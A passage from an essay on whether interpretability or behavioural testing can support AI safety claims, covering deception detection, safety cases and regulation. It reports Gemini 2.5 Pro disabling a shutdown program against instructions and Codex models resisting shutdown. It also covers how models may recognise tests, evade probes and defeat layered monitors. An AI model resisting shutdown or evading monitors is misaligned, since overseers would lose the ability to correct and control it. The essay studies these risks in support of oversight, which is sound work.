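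This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of everything a model does. But a safety claim usually concerns one property, and some properties have short explanations however large the model is. For example, a coding assistant with a trillion weights might pass its answers through an ordinary program that removes every command for deleting files. A reviewer would only have to understand that program to show that no such command reaches the user.

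Trained networks rarely have a single place where a safety property can be checked. A property such as "never inserts a vulnerability on purpose" could depend on any of the weights. A commenter on an essay by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, argues that answering even one narrow question perfectly requires accounting for all the model's detail, because structure hidden anywhere in it could make the answer wrong.

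However, an analyst can sometimes put an upper limit on the effect of the unexplained parts without describing them. Suppose a known circuit favours secure code by 5 logits, and each of a million other connections can change that figure by at most 0.000002. Together they can change it by at most 2, so the model will still prefer secure code. If the limits are looser, their combined worst case can exceed the 5-logit margin. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in one-layer transformers. An explanation of one safety property therefore need not be as large as the model, but no one has found a way to keep it short for the models that matter most.

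The compression argument also counts against representation engineering. In a model with 8,192 activations per layer, a steering direction is a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, summarizing terabytes of weights. Such a drastic summary will also miss unusual cases. A better argument for the method is that it is useful in practice. Hendrycks and Hiscott credit it with making models more honest and more resistant to attack.

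Hendrycks and Hiscott also think circuit research has a poor record. In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern in sentences, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the months of work on Chinchilla and the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders, and describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent".

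Judgements about which kind of interpretability research has succeeded depend partly on where people draw the boundary between approaches. To investigate Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, Anthropic's interpretability researchers steered the model, using some directions from a sparse autoencoder. Someone could count this as a success for representation engineering or for the research that produced the autoencoder.

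### Can anyone show that deception is absent?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025, partly in response to Amodei's essay, he explained why he no longer did. He agreed that tests cannot rule out deception, but thought it inconsistent to reject them for that reason while assuming interpretability could do better.

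It is easier to show that a mechanism such as deception is present in a model than that it is absent, because an analyst who finds no sign of it has to argue that they didn't overlook it. Nanda asks whether ruling deception out would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

Even if an analyst understood 99% of a network, it would be hard to say how likely they were to have missed a deceptive mechanism. The chance would be 1% if the mechanism were equally likely to be anywhere in the network, but the unexplained part is not a random sample. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from example text, so it is more likely to miss a feature that is rarely active, such as one that responds only to an unusual trigger. Nanda, by contrast, guesses that networks have a clean, interpretable part and a long tail of messy special cases. He thinks important capabilities, including deception,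 are probably in the clean part, but admits that he can't be sure.

A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the available tools miss the deception.

Testers can do more than ask a model whether it is deceptive. Nanda suggests asking many copies of the model the same questions, without letting them coordinate, and looking for inconsistencies. A tester could also edit the model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested. These methods make deception harder to sustain, but finding no deception still doesn't prove that the model is honest.

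Nanda therefore recommends a layered defence of imperfect methods that tend to fail in different cases. How much this helps depends on how developers combine the methods. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers, a second model that reads the written reasoning also catches 90%, and their misses are independent. If both check every answer and either can flag it, together they miss only 1% of deceptive answers.

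Nanda also proposes running a cheap probe on everything and using the expensive check only when the probe raises an alarm. This saves a lot of money, and the second check reduces false alarms. But the system catches a deceptive answer only if both methods detect it, so it misses 19% of such answers, more than either method would miss alone.

Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Three checks that each catch 90% of cases would meet it if they ran in parallel and missed cases independently. But they might all miss the same cases, and developers have very little data on real deception to help them rule that out.

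### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a task on which it can measure progress and tries the simplest methods first. It will use a complicated method if that method does better on the task.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how closely they copied a model's activations for a given number of active features. The copies improved, but the researchers could not tell how good a copy needed to be. They learned more from trying to put the autoencoders to use.

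One such use was classification. An ordinary probe uses all the activations, while a probe built on an autoencoder can use just a few named features. The second kind generally did not handle unfamiliar inputs better. Google DeepMind's researchers had expected it to, because it would rely on the relevant concept and not on accidental patterns in the training examples. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Attempts to use them to remove knowledge from a model were also disappointing. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for general readers, reports that such tools generally failed to outperform simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

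These results are less surprising given that an autoencoder calculates its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack. They can lose information, because the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. An autoencoder therefore improves a classifier only if its features make the right rule easier to learn.

The team cites one exception, a study in which autoencoders seemed to work better for classifiers that detect personal information, though they did worse on English-only data. Autoencoders have also led to unexpected findings. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying false answers came across features that indicated whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know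 when it could have answered. The team concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovery, but that simpler methods work better once researchers know what they are looking for.

The team's example of a simple method is an investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving maths problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers found the cause without needing access to activations or weights. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

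Other researchers later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The method also depends on models writing down their reasons. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, the simplest method will work less often, and tools that read activations will become more valuable.

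### Does deeper understanding carry over to new models?

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Gao defended complete understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares shallow methods to changing settings in broken software until it works, with no idea when it will break again. A developer who knows why a safety method works can tell which changes would stop it working. Gao thinks this matters because the most powerful future systems will probably look very different from current models.

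Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. For example, they can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the model gets worse. By the strictest measures, every existing technique scores zero. He sees this as a reason to work towards stricter measures, but it also shows how far researchers are from the goal.

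Gao's main evidence of progress is his team's work on weight-sparse models. The team can explain some behaviours of these models with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers that a head handles). The indirect-object circuit, which performs a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. But the team trained the sparse models to be readable, and Gao only guesses that the methods can be extended to existing models.

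Philosophers of science have studied a similar question in biology, which is whether a result in animals will hold for people. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. Test results alone show only that the two animals differ. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses how knowledge of the mechanism helps to show which animal is the better guide to humans. Mice are unusually good at neutralising the poison and humans are not, so rats are the better guide.

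Steel also considers the objection that scientists have to study the mechanism in humans to know that it matches the one in rats, and once they have done that, they may not need the rats. He replies that they need to compare only the steps at which the species are likely to differ.

Researchers don't yet know which steps those are. Wang and colleagues found differences even between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Until researchers can predict such differences, they will have to examine much of each new model.

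Shallow tools such as steering directions have to be validated again in each new model. A direction from one model may not work in another. Researchers can make a new one from a single pair of prompts, but they still have to check that it represents recognition of tests and not, for instance, ethical behaviour. Knowledge of the mechanism would help with that check, even if it covered only a small part of the network.

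Another commenter on Gao's essay points out that shallow tools can become less reliable with use. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a probe, the training may hide the problem from the probe without fixing it. The commenter thinks deeper understanding may be more resistant to this and would help developers correct the cause.

### Disagreements of fact, forecast and aim

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how much of a network people can read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* summarises his case. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which had looked like an arbitrary mixture.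 Cammarata says both contain a V-shaped outline and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames.

Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In his 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 2% of neurons were judged readable, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. Nanda objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

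The claim is still a notable reversal. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata had earlier left interpretability because he was pessimistic about its future, and Olah had suggested that much of what networks contain might be impossible to observe. Outside researchers could test the new claim by fixing a definition in advance and labelling randomly chosen neurons. But even if the 90% figure is right, a chain of 20 neurons would have only about a 12% chance of containing no exceptions, assuming the exceptions are scattered at random. Rare second functions would also remain a concern, as they are with the curve detectors.

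Other disagreements are about the future. Google DeepMind's researchers want results within about ten years and give particular weight to the possibility that AI will match humans at most tasks within two to five years. Even if Amodei is right that a reliable scan is five to ten years away, it could therefore arrive too late for them. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

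AI systems might also do much of the research themselves. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Nanda says he cannot predict what huge numbers of AI systems doing research would discover, and he allows that they might overturn his pessimism. A certifier would then need a way to check explanations written by AI systems, since those explanations might be mistaken or deceptive.

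People who agree on the facts and forecasts can still want different things from the research. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, but Lindsey reports that over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now wants to detect misbehaviour that doesn't appear in models' stated reasoning, and to find out why models have taken harmful actions, including cyberattacks on real systems. Lindsey explains the change by what safety work needs now, and doesn't cite a finding that full understanding is impossible.

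Google DeepMind's researchers accept that, strictly speaking, they have given up on complete reverse engineering, but they say this brings them closer to their real goal of making powerful AI go well. The commenter who thinks perfect answers need all of a model's detail sees little difference in practice between the two camps. The commenter asks why Gao's aim should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic if Gao would settle for explanations that are only more robust than today's. The commenter supports most of the research Gao wants, partly because it seems more likely to remain useful when models change.

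## What evidence do safety standards and safety cases accept?

Regulators already approve products that contain neural networks, although nobody can fully explain how those networks work. They may ask for tests of the finished product, explanations of its decisions, or process evidence (records of how the developers specified, built and checked it).

### Road vehicles, aviation and medicine

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise in a road vehicle when nothing has broken. If low sun dazzles a camera and the detector misses a pedestrian, every part may be working as designed. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They have to show that known hazards are under control and that they have searched hard enough for unknown ones. Borg and colleagues divided their tests of SMIRK in this way. Most of the evidence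 comes from tests in simulators, on test tracks and on roads, and developers compare the results with targets they set in advance.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, puts more weight on process. Developers derive safety requirements for the network, define what the training and test data must contain, check that the data meets that definition, and keep monitoring the network after release. If the data must include wheelchair users, a reviewer can spot their absence before anyone runs a test. Explainability can support the safety argument, but developers can make the argument without circuit analysis.

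Ashmore and colleagues had organised their 2019 survey of assurance methods similarly, into data collection, training, verification and deployment. If verification fails, the developer returns to the data or the training. Ashmore and colleagues call interpretability a key property for assurance, but their verification stage consists of testing and formal proof.

Aviation authorities rely heavily on process evidence because nobody can test long enough to demonstrate the extremely low failure rates they require. Developers of ordinary flight software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but they can't trace requirements to a network's weights in the same way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance" in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Applicants document how they chose the data and how they trained and checked the network,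 and give evidence that it will perform well on inputs it has not seen.

Of the three sectors, aviation comes closest to requiring explanations. EASA wants engineers and accident investigators to be able to examine how a system reached a result, and pilots to receive information they can understand in time to use it. The explanation doesn't have to describe a circuit. EASA also expects some networks to remain partly opaque, and asks developers to reduce the resulting risk in other ways. They might add an independent monitor or a conventional backup system.

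Medical regulators rely mainly on testing. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, under which developers should keep test data separate from training data, test the device in clinically relevant conditions and monitor it in use. Later principles on transparency encourage developers to explain a device's logic to users where they can. In practice, the clinical evidence can be limited, because most AI devices in the United States reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, often without a new clinical trial.

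None of these documents requires circuit analysis. Regulators may still consider it useful, but they could hardly demand evidence that no manufacturer can yet supply.

### The comparison with medicines

Advocates of testing often point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood, such as paracetamol and lithium. Trials and long use have shown the benefits and harms of these drugs. In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argued that current explanation methods can't show whether a healthcare AI's decision about a particular patient is right, and recommended rigorous validation instead.

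A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had had heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Knowing how the drugs affected irregular heartbeats was not enough to predict their effect on survival. An accurate but incomplete circuit could mislead a certifier in the same way.

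The usual reply is that a language model, unlike a drug, might change its behaviour because it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether test results could ever distinguish a model that does this from one that doesn't.

Patients also react to being in a trial, so researchers do not tell them whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Similarly, testers would have to keep a language model from detecting that it is being tested.

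Regulators have already dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to reduce pollution only then. Researchers exposed the discrepancy with a more realistic behavioural test, measuring emissions on the road, and others later found the code that caused it in the cars' software. The road test worked because the cars did not detect it, and testers of a language model can't assume that the model will fail to detect theirs.

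The reply is much weaker for a pedestrian detector or a model that predicts stroke outcomes. These networks may do worse in use because the inputs differ from those in the tests, but there is little reason to suspect that they recognise an evaluation and respond to it. The comparison with medicines therefore works fairly well for them.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, don't have equally established standards to follow, but some have started to write safety cases. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated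 that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a review that took six people about four person-months. For each group of test results, they asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim being assessed were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does badly on these tasks, but weak support for the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use.

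One reason is that the tests overlapped. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so Barrett and colleagues counted the 11 as only about three distinct tests. If each distinct test doubled the odds that the claim is true, 11 independent tests would raise even odds to 2,048 to 1, a probability of 99.95%, while three would raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. The reviewers did not publish numerical estimates of this kind because they considered the inputs too subjective.

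The tests also recorded only what the model did. A model might fail to change the file because it did not understand its situation, was bad at using the tools, or understood and chose not to act. Google DeepMind did not use interpretability to distinguish these possibilities. The reviewers object that the case relies "almost exclusively on one evidence type" and includes no argument that behavioural testing is adequate for such a serious claim. They point out that traditional safety engineers combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, design rationale, process evidence and independent assessment.

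This gives only limited support to circuit analysis, because many of the reviewers' criticisms concern problems that circuit analysis could not resolve. For example, the safety case did not define "severe harm" or specify who inside Google would use the model, with what tools and under what supervision.

The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, although nobody had hidden anything. A coding assistant with excessive permissions could cause similar damage by mistake, even if an analyst had shown that it had no deceptive mechanism.

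To counter the developer's bias towards its own conclusion, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They praised the company for publishing it, and they regard the gaps as typical of the field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also finds significant limitations in existing work on safety cases for frontier AI.

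### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case for deployment comes too late if a model can cause harm while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

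Most of the proposed evidence concerns processes and safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers would review training tasks for opportunities to cheat, isolate the models and keep tamper-proof records of what the models do. They would also track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which they would block further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

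IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the headings of the guidelines, and none mentions circuits. He thinks the guidelines are a good list of aspirations, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, for example from research to internal use.

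### Combining tests and internals in a system card

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports both the model's statements about being tested and evidence from its internal representations. From the behavioural evidence alone, a reader might assume that the model had not recognised a test whenever it did not mention one. The internal evidence undermines that assumption, which helps the reader judge how far to trust the test results.

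Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has examined how much such assessments contribute to a safety argument. The assessments support a claim of low risk only if they reliably detect misalignment. This requires that the model cannot evade detection and that training has not made misbehaviour harder to see without removing it. Internal evidence can help with both conditions, but a certifier would need to know how often the internal methods miss problems.

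### Proposals to make circuits part of audits

Some researchers want circuit-level evidence to have a formal role. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, propose building models so that auditors can inspect them. Developers would design models with separable modules, sparse connections and permanent logs linking each decision to the circuits that produced it. Certification bodies could repeat standard interventions on every new version to check that important circuits still worked the same way. Insurers could use the same evidence to set premiums, and buyers could require it in contracts.

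For example, they suggest that a regulator could use modular circuits to confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination law. This would work only if the circuits were complete. A lending model might have a clean circuit for assessing income, while another pathway used an applicant's address as a proxy for race. A regulator could look for unequal treatment more directly by comparing the model's decisions about similar applicants of different races, but that test would not show how any difference arose.

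Sengupta and colleagues propose a plan but do not test it. They concede that current methods need a lot of computing power and expert labour, that these methods do not yet scale to frontier models, and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling explanation of a model fails under scrutiny. Such an explanation could give a regulator false confidence during an audit.

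*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out eight requirements for audits of this kind. They cover a sequence of work that would look roughly like this for the coding assistant:

1. A security specialist defines the safety property, for example that the assistant never weakens code because of who the customer is.
2. A technical auditor locates the relevant circuits and validates them.
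3. The auditor explains the circuits in terms the specialist understands, and estimates how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
4. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditor checks that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

According to the paper, current methods fail on two critical requirements. They can't locate circuits automatically at the necessary scale, or translate them faithfully into the specialist's concepts with a measured level of coverage. Both failures occur in the middle of the sequence, so a specialist may define a sensible property and never receive an explanation relevant to it.

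The coverage estimate is particularly important for a legal decision. Suppose an auditor reports that customer names do not affect the security of the code, and the explanation covers 99% of requests. If the assistant handles a million requests a day, the finding doesn't apply to 10,000 of them. Without the estimate, a regulator might assume the finding applies to every request.

### Can outsiders check the evidence?

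Most people can understand a transcript in which a coding assistant inserts a password-stealing program, because they can read the request and the code or ask an independent programmer to do so. To assess a claim about a deception circuit, they would have to understand how the analyst chose the features, the prompts and the ablation method. Few outsiders could do this, and even the developer's own researchers might believe a mistaken explanation.

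Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* applies this objection to costly decisions, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose an interpretability tool indicates that a proposed action would be disastrous, but nobody can see why, even after hearing an explanation. Decision-makers would probably not act on the tool's output alone, even if the tool had strong scientific support. The post argues that evidence for such decisions must ultimately rest on behaviour people can understand.

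Interpretability can still help produce that evidence. An analyst who suspects that the year triggers a circuit can give the model a request dated 2024 and show everyone the vulnerable code it writes. Redwood Research cautions that enough effort to provoke bad behaviour might make any model look misaligned. An auditor should therefore report how hard they searched and whether the input could occur in ordinary use.

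The objection concerns what will persuade people, not what is true. If a probe reliably predicts misbehaviour, a developer should take its warnings seriously even if the public would not, and could tighten supervision of the model at once. Companies could also agree in advance how to respond to a specified internal warning, so that they don't have to persuade everyone afterwards.

Waiting for behavioural evidence is also risky, because a model that hides its misbehaviour well may never produce a convincing transcript of it, or may do so only after causing serious harm.

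Outsiders also can't check every behavioural measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before building systems above agreed capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Checking them would require access to the models and the test text.

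### What auditors can see and what the law requires

Outside evaluators of commercial models can usually only send prompts and read the outputs. Developers sometimes also give them the model's written reasoning or a version with safeguards switched off, but rarely share the weights because they worry about theft and revealing commercial secrets. Developers could reduce both risks by letting evaluators run approved experiments on the developers' computers. An evaluator could then ablate a component and observe the effect without taking a copy of the model.

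Access to documents is also limited. Barrett and colleagues had no hazard analysis or description of the oversight arrangements beyond what Google DeepMind had published. They recommend that developers disclose what additional evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. More serious deployment decisions would justify giving reviewers more access.

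The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Providers may use evidence from a model's internals, but the act doesn't require circuit analysis.

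Under the act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the provider's interface or by further technical means, including source code. This power applies only in particular cases and doesn't entitle every outside auditor to the weights.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can comply without commissioning an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act also centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

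Companies can meet several of these duties through one set of procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the Californian and European laws. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released externally, but also to some internal models that could circumvent oversight. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026, four months before it proposed safety cases for training runs.
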